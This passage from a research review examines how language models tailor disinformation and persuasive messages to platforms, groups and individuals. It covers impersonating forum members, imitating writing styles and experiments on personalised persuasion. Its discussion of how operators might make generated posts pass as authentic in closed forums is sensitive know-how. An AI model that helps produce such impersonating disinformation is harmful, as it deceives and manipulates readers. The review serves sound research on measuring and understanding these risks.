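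The leaflet for retired readers offered newspapers, large print and a seat, and contained no nostalgia. AI-TRAITS does not show whether nostalgia or offers like these are closer to what people in their seventies write or like to read.

### Platforms and smaller languages

In January 2026, Macko tested tailoring to platforms as well as to groups, using 16 open models and ten languages, most of them Central European. Half of the 17,280 requests were for texts supporting a false story and half for texts opposing it. Every request named a platform (Mastodon, Telegram or X), and two thirds also named a group, either European conservatives or urban residents. Three other models scored the texts from 0 to 3.

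In the headline result, 47% of texts showed at least some tailoring to their platform and 37% showed at least some to their group. These are the shares of texts that scored above zero, and merely mentioning the group is enough to score above zero on the group scale.

English texts scored highest, averaging 1.52 out of 3, followed by German at 0.99. Estonian came last at 0.60. Much of this gap comes from the models' weaker basic competence in other languages. Nearly a third of the texts in languages other than English and German contained noise, and a quarter of the Slovak texts were not in Slovak. The markers may also be better at English. The gap varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B scored 2.50 in English and 1.91 in Estonian, while Mistral Nemo scored 2.31 and 0.32.

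The best model overall was Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. However, its texts averaged 340 words, and an ordinary post on X holds only 280 characters. Long Telegram posts can't explain the average, because Macko capped every text at 1,000 tokens. The markers may have taken the long texts for threads, or looked at hashtags and tone and ignored the length. Either way, the scores probably overstate how many of these texts someone could post unedited.

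The generated texts again fitted conservatives better than the other group, but the texts written for conservatives fitted their platforms worst. Fitting both a reader and a platform seems harder than fitting either alone.

### Real style and caricature

Finding out whether a model has captured a group's style requires comparing its text with the group's own writing. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for poorer and richer communities on Reddit and YouTube. They gave GPT-5 and three open models the first 25 words of a real post or video caption, asked them to write the rest, and compared their text with the original ending on 94 measures of vocabulary, grammar and style.

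The real posts differed only slightly between communities. Reddit posts from poorer communities scored 7.0 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs, and those from richer communities scored 7.2. The models reproduced some of the differences. Their continuations of posts from poorer communities contained more pronouns and adverbs, which are signs of informality, as the real posts did.

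The researchers then added the writer's social status to the prompt. With this label, all four models exaggerated the real style, using shorter words for the poorer writers than those writers had used themselves, and longer words for the richer ones. Without the label, word length had hardly differed. Mistral and Qwen also wrote longer posts for the richer communities, whose members actually write shorter ones.

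Twenty-five words is a small sample, and the researchers sorted communities by subject (poverty and benefits versus hobbies such as golf and sailing) without knowing anyone's income. The findings are therefore about forums rather than income groups, which is hardly a drawback for a report on tailoring text to forums.

Stereotypes also appear when a model writes *for* a group. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large for short climate messages aimed at men and women of different ages. Messages for men and young people were more assertive, and those for women and older people were warmer and more hedged. Adding a theme and a region to the prompt, as a real campaign would, widened the differences. The study had no human-written messages for comparison, so it can't show whether human campaigners would have stereotyped less.

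Models portray some groups more uniformly than others. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models described themselves in the role of various personas. The descriptions for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas used more words that marked them as members of their group, and varied less in meaning.

Caricature matters more when an operation impersonates members of a group than when it only addresses them. A leaflet with too much nostalgia is still recognisably meant for older readers, but an account posing as an older reader has to sound like one, and exaggeration could give it away.

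### Imitating people from samples

Giving a model writing samples ought to reduce caricature, since it no longer has to guess how people write. Gupta and Ishihara ran the most recent test, using six models available in January 2026. They chose the 100 Amazon reviewers in their pool whose style varied least, which should have made the task easier. The models wrote 2,400 reviews of product types that the samples didn't cover.

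The pass mark was a cosine distance of 0.2648, the value that best separated pairs of reviews by one person from pairs by two people. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5's 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast's 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. GPT-5.2's imitations were on average 0.45 away from the samples they imitated, further than the average of 0.37 between reviews by two different people.

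The models seem to have strong tendencies of their own. When Gupta and Ishihara mapped the embeddings of the reviews, those by most models clustered together, away from those by the people the models were meant to imitate.

Gemini's lead is less impressive because of the copying described earlier. It copied even when the prompt forbade it, so nobody knows how well it imitates without copying. The other five models repeated fewer sentences from the samples than people repeat from their own earlier reviews. This is also a flaw, because people have pet phrases and a good imitation would include some of them.

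It isn't obvious how this carries over to groups. A forum has many different writers, so a post has more ways to fit in there than it would if it had to match one consistent reviewer. But that only helps if the text falls within the range of human writing, and most of these models' reviews didn't.

Most forums consist of informal writing, which is also the hardest kind to imitate. Wang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on samples from 400 everyday authors. For four of the models, they report how often a program placed the right author among its top five guesses. It did so for 90% of genuine Reddit posts but only 26% to 36% of the imitations. For news articles, the figures were 95% for genuine articles and 87% to 93% for imitations, though much of that success came from topic.

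A second program judged whether two texts had the same author. It accepted about 96% of the imitated emails, but it also accepted 85% of emails written without any samples, so the samples raised the rate by only about 11 percentage points. It accepted only about one in five of the imitated blog posts.

The gap may be narrowing. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, cites a study of Japanese texts in which OpenAI's o1 came closer to human writing than the older GPT-4o. But Mikros also reviews several comparisons in which imitations could still be told apart from genuine texts. In one of them, GPT-4o's imitations of a literary author resembled one another but differed from the author's own work. Gupta and Ishihara's results show that the gap was still wide for most models in January 2026, and none of these imitation tests includes a model released since then.

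### Passing in a forum

Two studies come closer to the situation of an operator who wants to join a conversation. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Gemini wrote comments for threads on the science forum r/Science. The emotions in its comments matched those in the real ones 82% of the time on average, but only 59% when the researchers counted just the significant emotions. Love and surprise had some of the highest scores, about 99%, probably because comments about science rarely express either. Gemini did worse on joy and anger. It also wrote more formally than Reddit users generally do, which the researchers suggest could expose it.

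Ordinary readers may not notice that a conversation was generated. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed people real Reddit conversations side by side with conversations on the same topic by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. Participants mistook the generated conversation for the human one 39% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so they could tell the difference, but not reliably.

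Their task was to spot a machine, whereas a forum's regulars have to spot an outsider, human or not, with years of reading the forum to draw on. A test of this could use harmless messages, which would avoid the ethical objection to showing people disinformation written for them. For example, regulars of the town's forum could read ten posts about the library's new hours, five by members and five by a model, and pick out the ones that members didn't write. None of the studies above included such a test.

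## Why familiar wording may persuade

A post that reads as if a regular member of the group wrote it may not change anyone's mind. Psychologists have suggested four reasons why it might: the wording is easier to read, the writer seems to belong to the reader's group, the message feels personally relevant, or it fits the reader's values. Personal relevance and fit with values depend more on a message's topic than on its style. Most of the evidence comes from messages written by people.

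### Ease of reading

People tend to believe a statement more readily when it is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. *Mimicry is Presidential* (Romero, Swaab and colleagues, 2015) summarises older experiments on fluency, including findings that people judged trivia statements truer if they had met them before and remembered rhyming phrases better than non-rhyming ones. If familiar wording works the same way, retired readers should find the library's leaflet slightly more believable than the teenagers' post, with its "Tues + Thurs", although both give the same hours.

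This evidence is indirect, since repetition and rhyme aren't the same as a familiar style. Fluency also gives little reason to expect a gain from tailoring a message that nearly everyone can already read easily, such as "The library will be open until 9 p.m. on Tuesdays and Thursdays." The gain should be larger when the plain version is full of jargon.

### Sounding like one of the group

According to communication accommodation theory, people converge on another person's way of speaking to seem closer to them, or diverge from it to stress a difference. Some of this is probably automatic. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues found that Reddit users matched function words more when they replied quickly and formality more when they replied slowly, which suggests that matching formality is more deliberate.

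If readers take familiar language as a sign of membership, a poor imitation should help little or even backfire. In *Se Habla Español*, Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta (2023) tested this with recordings of a fictional candidate for a US state legislature. The candidate was Hispanic or Anglo (white and not Hispanic), and spoke either entirely in English or partly in Spanish with a native or non-native accent. Among Hispanic listeners, native-sounding Spanish raised support for both candidates, while non-native Spanish did not raise support for the Anglo candidate and lowered it for the Hispanic candidate. A second experiment gave the same results.

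Fluency alone can't explain this, because the accent was just as hard to follow whichever candidate had it. Listeners seem to have judged what the accent implied about the speaker. But a language is a much stronger signal than a forum's abbreviations. Zárate and colleagues argue that good Spanish is a signal partly because it takes a long time to learn. A forum's habits used to take time to learn too, but a model can now copy some of them in seconds, so they should become less convincing as readers learn this.

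### Matching an opponent in a debate

Matching someone's style can also look like deference. Researchers found that Larry King adapted his voice to high-status guests on his television talk show, while lower-status guests adapted theirs to him. Voters might therefore see a politician who matches an opponent's style as a follower. Accommodation theory and fluency suggest instead that such a politician would seem more attentive and be easier to understand.

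Romero and colleagues tested these rival predictions on 26 US presidential debates from 1976 to 2012. For each of eight categories of function words, they measured how often a candidate used the category right after the previous speaker had used it. Some of this happens by chance because everybody uses articles and prepositions, so the researchers shuffled the order of the turns 10,000 times and calculated how many standard deviations the real figure was from the shuffled average. If a candidate used an article in 75% of replies to turns containing one, and the shuffled debates averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the score for articles would be 2.

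A candidate's overall score was the average of the scores for the eight categories. Romero and colleagues preferred this to the usual language style matching score, which compares percentages of words, because many categories don't appear in a short turn. The two measures correlated at 0.62.

To measure the effect on voters, the study compared each candidate's median Gallup poll result before and after each debate. Candidates who matched more than expected by chance gained 0.81 points on average, and those who matched less lost 0.73. The relationship held after allowing for fixed differences between candidates and between election years. Candidates who rose in the polls also tended to match more as the debate went on, while those who fell tended to match less.

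These results count against the idea that matching makes a candidate look weak. But the data are observational, and a candidate who is debating well may simply listen better and answer more directly. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because one candidate's gain in the polls is usually the other's loss.

Romero and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 70 people read one of two real transcripts of a simulated job negotiation. The job candidate did more of the matching in one, and the recruiter did more in the other. Readers rated who had negotiated better on a scale from 1 (the candidate) to 5 (the recruiter). The average rating was 2.00 when the candidate did more matching and 2.59 when the recruiter did. The two negotiations had equally good outcomes and similar amounts of emotional language, but the experiment used only one transcript of each kind, so some other difference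 between them could explain the result.

The bigger problem for tailored disinformation is that the debate scores measure how closely candidates matched their opponents, the moderators and other questioners, rather than the voters at home. A candidate who picks up a rival's phrases may sound less like those voters. The findings may apply to an account that argues with one member of a forum while others look on, but they are weak evidence about a leaflet written in its readers' style.

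### Matching the person to be persuaded

ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, offers a closer test. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) compared 3,456 pairs of arguments. The two arguments in each pair answered the same post and covered similar topics, but only one had won a delta.

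Tan and colleagues' comparison of winning and losing replies gives no clear evidence that matching the original post's style helps a reply win. Very common words that also appeared in the post, such as "the" and "of", made up a larger share of the vocabulary in winning replies than in losing ones. But winning replies also tended to be longer, and when the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the winners shared fewer of these words with the post than the losers did. Cutting a reply can distort it, so this reversal doesn't prove that the original result was false.

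Winning replies shared fewer content words (the words that carry the topic) with the post than losing replies did, with or without cutting, plausibly because persuasive replies raised points the poster hadn't considered. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these differences caused the persuasion.

Winning replies also used calmer words, so imitating an angry forum may make a message less persuasive. But *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) cites an earlier study of online arguments in which answering conflict with conflict made persuasion more likely.

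### Relevance and careful reading

The elaboration likelihood model describes two routes by which a message can persuade. Readers take the central route, weighing the arguments carefully, when they have both the motivation and the ability to think the message over. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as whether the source looks credible. *MegaFake* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a dataset of machine-written fake news, points out that people who skim online tend to rely on cues.

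A familiar style is a cue, so it should work best on readers who are hardly paying attention. Personal relevance, by contrast, should give people a reason to read carefully. A teenager with exams in May might read the library's notice twice and plan a week around it, but would also be more likely than a casual reader to check the hours on the library's door. Tailoring a false message to its readers' concerns could therefore expose its weaknesses.

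Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, report that earlier reviews mostly found average correlations below 0.10 between persuasion and tailoring to traits such as age or beliefs such as perceived risk. At 0.10, if attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who gets the tailored message ends up more favourable than about 58% of those who get the other message, compared with 50% if tailoring had no effect. Those studies measured the total effect of tailoring, so they can't show how much of it came from people feeling the message was relevant to them.

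### Fit with values

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' own meta-analysis covers 702 experiments with 206,482 people, in which researchers matched messages to people's motives, such as their goals and values. For instance, a recruiter seeking volunteers might stress networking to people who want to build relationships and the benefits to society to people who want to help others. Matching had an average correlation of 0.20 with persuasion, which corresponds to about 66% rather than 58%.

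This explanation has the best support of the four. It also has the least to do with style, since the networking appeal could be written as formally as the retired readers' leaflet or as casually as the teenagers' post.

An average of 0.20 is also fairly high for research on how to write a message. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reviews 1,149 studies of 30 ways to vary a message and reports a typical average correlation of about 0.10. The likely range for a new study usually includes negative values, so a choice that works on average may still backfire in a particular campaign.

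### The cost of a wrong guess

Matching had larger effects in the meta-analysis when the comparison message conflicted with the reader's motives. In such experiments, it is unclear whether the matched message persuaded readers or the conflicting one put them off. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated these effects by adding a neutral message. They showed each of 1,101 Americans one of three adverts for a fictional charity that worked to reduce crime. In the liberal version, the charity offered education to people with criminal records. In the conservative version, it set up neighbourhood watch groups, and in the neutral version, it arranged meetings with community leaders.

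According to a statistical model of the results, moderate liberals liked the charity 0.07 standard deviations more after the liberal advert, and 1.05 less after the conservative advert, than they did after the neutral one. Without the neutral advert, the experiment would have shown only the difference of 1.12 between the matched and mismatched messages, and the gain from tailoring would have looked much larger than 0.07.

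Suppose a campaign has to guess the politics of moderate liberals and, compared with a neutral advert, gains 0.07 for a right guess and loses 1.05 for a wrong one. It would have to guess right about 94% of the time to break even. Language models are far less reliable than that at guessing politics from most people's posts. However, the adverts stated their politics openly, and Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect subtler appeals to provoke less resistance. Strongly liberal and strongly conservative people responded better to matched adverts than to neutral ones, so a partisan forum is a safer target than a mixed audience.

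### Visible pandering and unsuitable sources

Even correctly targeted wording can fail if readers notice the targeting. Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, told 2,500 Americans about a fictional candidate for Congress who vowed to "work hard on behalf of" one group. When the group was the middle class, average support was near 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. It was about 30 for most of the narrower appeals, to Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. These appeals generally won little extra support within the groups, and people outside the groups penalised the candidate. Their later article, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), concludes that the penalties were large enough to cancel out the gains.

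Using a group's language can also alienate people outside it. With policies held constant, Flores and Coppock (2018) found that Spanish-language adverts raised a candidate's support by 5 percentage points among bilingual Americans in two of three experiments. Americans who spoke only English reacted very negatively. This reaction matters less when outsiders never see the message, which is one reason closed groups appeal to operators.

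A message can also suit its readers but not its supposed source. In Hersh and Schaffner's experiment, the appeal to religious conservatives scored 40.5 when the candidate was a Republican and 23.4 when the same candidate was a Democrat. A message's style can also be wrong for its source. If the library printed "library's open til 9 tues n thurs" on its official letterhead, pupils might well take it for a prank, although the same words would look normal in their group chat.

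### Firm opinions

Some readers won't change their minds however well a message suits them. On ChangeMyView, posters have to accept that they may be wrong, yet most discussions didn't change the poster's view. Tan and colleagues found that a challenger had virtually no chance of success after five rounds of back-and-forth with the poster.

It is also hard to tell from people's writing who is open to persuasion. Human judges did no better than guessing. Given one poster who later changed their mind and one who didn't, a program that used their original posts ranked the first higher only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An operator who can imitate a forum's style still has little idea which members might be persuaded.

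### Copying a source instead of the reader

Fake news often imitates a newspaper rather than its readers. *MegaFake* explains this with linguistic signalling theory, according to which readers treat style as evidence about whoever is communicating. A false story in the sober style of a reputable outlet borrows some of that outlet's credibility, while sensational language makes a story less trustworthy. Here is the library's news in a newspaper's style:

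> The town library will stay open until 9 p.m. on Tuesdays and Thursdays from 1 March, the council announced on Monday.

Disinformation can imitate how its readers write, which suggests that the writer is one of them. It can also imitate a newspaper, which suggests that a professional has checked the facts. A teenager might trust newspaper style more precisely because no teenager writes that way to friends. One text can rarely give both impressions, but a casual post that links to a newspaper-style article can. An experiment on only one of these kinds of imitation is therefore weak evidence about the other.

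*MegaFake* contains about 45,000 articles that models rewrote in a mainstream or tabloid style. People rated a sample of the whole dataset for fluency, toxicity and general quality, but those ratings don't show whether a sober style made false stories more believable.

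## What experiments find about tailored messages

Suppose a town council wants residents to support paying to keep the library open late. A researcher randomly divides residents into four groups and gives each group a different text to read. Afterwards, everyone rates their support from 0 to 100.

| What the group reads | Average support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| A good generic message | 56 |
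| A message tailored to the reader | 56.8 |
| A message tailored to someone else | 54 |

The correctly tailored message moved opinion by 6.8 points and the generic message moved it by 6, so tailoring added 0.8 points. The wrongly tailored message moved opinion by 4 points. Comparing only the two tailored messages would have shown a difference of 2.8 points, but 2 of those points arise because a bad match made the message less effective, as with the charity adverts shown to moderate liberals.

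A gain of 0.8 is also very hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's answers and *δ* is the difference. If *σ* is 25 points, about 220 people per group are enough to detect the 6.8-point effect of the message. Detecting the 2.8-point difference takes about 1,300 per group, and detecting the gain from tailoring takes more than 15,000. Asking for people's opinions beforehand as well reduces all three numbers, but not the ratio between them. A small experiment can therefore show that a model persuades people without being able to show whether tailoring helped.

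### Matching messages to personality

The experiments that found gains in early 2024 matched messages to personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) used real political adverts from Facebook and a single trait, openness to experience, roughly how much a person enjoys novelty. A program scored each advert on its estimated appeal to open people. In two studies, 440 and 804 people in Britain rated ten adverts for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. They gave lower ratings to adverts whose openness scores were further from their own.

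The researchers then asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to rephrase adverts for people high or low in openness, and tested each model's versions on about 800 people. The effect of a match narrowly missed statistical significance with GPT-3 (p = 0.057). With ChatGPT it was significant but tiny, at about 0.03 points for each standard deviation of mismatch, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the original adverts. The original adverts had different subjects, whereas the models wrote two versions of the same advert, so the effect may have shrunk because topic matters more than wording, or only because the models didn't change the wording very well.

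Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up. They simulated 100,000 readers and estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more of them. But they counted readers as persuaded if their rating of the advert passed the middle of the scale, and did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind about the advert's cause. They also didn't test a neutral rewrite, so it is unclear how much of the difference is a gain from matching and how much is a loss from mismatching.

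*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the simplest, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advert for an outgoing person and another for a quiet one, and participants compared the two. Extraverts tended to prefer the advert written for the outgoing person. Other studies covered trainers, exercise and climate action, and matched messages to moral values as well as personality. Of 33 effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

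Nearly all of these effects come from comparing a matched message with a mismatched one, and Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the matched message was more persuasive or the mismatched one less so. Only their last study included a generic advert. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and had ChatGPT write each person two adverts aimed at their most extreme trait, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike trainers. The personalised Rome advert scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, and people said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For the trainers, neither difference was significant.

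The Rome result is a gain from tailoring in the strict sense, but the generic advert was a weak comparison because its prompt asked only for a short advert. The generic example printed in the article has about 70 words, excluding hashtags, while the three personalised examples have about 90 to 120, so some of the gain may come from length and detail. The researchers also had each person's answers to a 30-question personality test. An operator guessing personality from posts would match messages to people much less accurately.

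### Matching messages to demographics

Campaigns usually know people's age and party better than their personality. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested messages tailored to such facts on 8,587 Americans, with the same four groups as in the library example. In July 2023, GPT-4 wrote each participant an argument of about 200 words. It received between one and nine facts about the reader for the tailored messages, such as age, occupation, religion and party, and incorrect facts for the wrongly tailored ones.

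The table gives the rise in support, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic message, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.226). They did significantly worse on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no reliable difference.

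Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that accurate information about a reader might make a message worse because the best arguments for a policy may be much the same for everyone, and tailoring leads the model to use other ones. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what the groups believed, or reduced each group to a stereotype that put its members off. Participants were 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written a message when it was correctly tailored than when it was generic, so the tailoring may have sounded slightly artificial.

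The study is less conclusive than its averages suggest. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way on the difference, so tailoring could still produce a gain of up to about 0.8 points. When the psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage.

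In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write political messages that imitated the language and beliefs of US parties. Among 4,955 people, these messages were no more persuasive overall than ones GPT-4 wrote without playing a partisan. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues.

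*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) reports two further experiments, one of them on immigration, in which most of the AI treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring the message nor holding a conversation was demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic message.

### The 81.2% and 64.4% figures

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from live debates. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for short written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition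 from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

Both headline figures compare GPT-4 given personal facts with a human not given them. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with those facts. The 64.4% figure expresses the same result as a share, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal 1.812/2.812, or 0.644. It means that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive.

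Both figures include any advantage GPT-4 has over people without tailoring, so the gain from tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) gives the p-value for that difference as 0.07. Because of a calculation error, the original article had reported the difference as significant (p = 0.04), and many readers took this as proof that personalisation works. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise.

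Converted in the same way as the headline figure, this means the personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive about 60% of the time, where 50% would be no gain. That would be a substantial advantage if real, but the study had too few debates, only 150 for each kind of opponent, to tell whether it was. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't, and possibly a little worse.

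The misreading has affected later research. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, treated 81.2% as the effect of personalisation when they calculated how many participants they needed. Every persuasive text in their study was personalised, so the experiment can't measure the gain from tailoring. It does show that using personal facts doesn't guarantee an effect. GPT-4's personalised arguments on ten political questions moved people no more than a neutral text did (*d* = −0.01).

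### Personalisation beside other methods

Measuring a gain of less than a point takes a very large experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants reported their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after.

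The researchers personalised the models in three ways. The first put the participant's starting opinion, and their reasons for it, in the prompt. The second fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with this information and nine facts such as age and party. The third used a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, to pick the reply it predicted would best persuade that person. Together, these methods added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment.

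The table sets this beside the other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model without personal data, developer-trained models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model without personal data, open models | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
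| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |

Prompting for facts raised persuasion by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 points, and extra training for persuasion raised it by as much as 51%. The reward model raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, but it added only 0.63 points to models that their developers had already trained extensively. Someone using a small open model would therefore gain far more from training it to persuade than from personalising its messages, while the two gains are closer for someone using a leading commercial model.

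This is the strongest evidence that tailoring works, and that its effect is small. But it comes from conversations, in which even a model that starts with no personal data soon learns something about the person. If a resident objects that late opening costs too much, any competent model will address the cost. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing about someone in advance. That knowledge could help more in a leaflet or a post, which can't respond to objections, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no sign of this in the single messages they tested.

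### Donations and petitions

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured persuasion by donations rather than reported opinions. American participants received a 10-cent bonus that they could keep or share among six real cancer charities. Each charity had a post of up to 280 characters, written by GPT-4.5 or by a person. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone unlike the reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

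In the first study, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant (p = 0.010) but amounted to about a quarter of a cent. Participants divided one small budget among posts on the same page, so the result is better evidence of which posts they preferred than of how much money tailoring would raise by itself.

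It isn't clear that GPT-4.5 caused the 2.6-point gain, which combines the results for human and machine posts. The second study reused the machine-written posts from the first and replaced only the human-written ones. Behavioural scientists wrote the original human posts, while members of the public wrote the new ones, tailoring them to people like themselves and competing for a bonus. Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between human and machine posts in how tailoring affected donations, but the new participants, the better-informed human writers, or both could explain the change between studies.

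In the second study, participants rated correctly tailored and generic machine-written posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), and wrongly tailored ones less persuasive (4.55). Donations, by contrast, were higher with correctly tailored posts than with generic ones, and barely lower with wrongly tailored ones.

A much larger study found a similar gap between opinions and actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about something neutral. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. A prompt for facts about the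 issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test personalisation in this study, but their results are a reason for caution about nearly all the research on it, because a method that adds 0.43 points to opinions might have a larger or smaller effect on actions. They compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between changes in opinion and action. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who didn't. An operator in a like-minded forum may care more about getting members to act than about changing their minds, and the 10-cent donations are the closest evidence here on whether tailoring helps with that.

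### Hidden signals from the body

A model can also adapt to a person's reactions during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. The model always took the opposite side. In some conversations it received the measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone.

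Before participants knew about the adaptation, they rated the adapting model 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across the whole study, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the adapting model's side than towards the ordinary model's, also on a seven-point scale. Opinions moved at least somewhat towards the model's side in 25 of 47 conversations with adaptation and 12 of 46 without.

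These effects are much larger than 0.43 points out of 100, but a study of 24 people recruited through a university can't establish their size. The experiment also doesn't show that the signals mattered. The ordinary model received neither the measurements nor the instruction to adapt its tone, and the adapting model asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more confident. The experiment lacked an equivalent of wrong tailoring, in which the model would receive the same instructions but someone else's heart rate. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the change in manner and not from knowledge of the person.

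### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. The three studies in which Summerfield and colleagues saw no significant gain had measured attitudes. When researchers asked people to rate messages, tailored ones scored higher. Someone can find an advert well suited to people like them and still not change their mind. The gains from matching messages to personality are mostly in ratings or in what people say they would pay. In a study where each person saw only one version of a message, Matz and colleagues found a significant effect on ratings but none on willingness to pay.

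Pooling the studies doesn't remove this problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria. They measured different outcomes, including attitude change, support for policies, intentions, compliance and how effective people thought a message was.

The benefit of tailoring also depends on how good the generic message is. The personalised Rome advert was compared with a bland generic one, but Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and asked it to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect. Their generic messages were already good, so tailoring could add less.

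None of the experiments above measured the gain from tailoring with a model released after the spring of 2025. Generic messages have probably improved since then. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people, and found that the models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. Newer models may also be better at tailoring, so it is hard to predict whether the gain from tailoring has grown or shrunk.

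The studies also differed in the subject of the message and the trait or value it was tailored to. A weekend in Rome gives a writer more ways to suit the reader than a pair of trainers does, because it can be about museums, nightlife or doing nothing. Tailoring to openness and extraversion gave more consistent results than tailoring to agreeableness. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 707-issue study, models told to use moral reframing, which means arguing from the other person's values, did worse than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. This is surprising, because matching a message to the reader's motives works well when people write it. Appeals to values may have displaced facts, which moved people most in those conversations.

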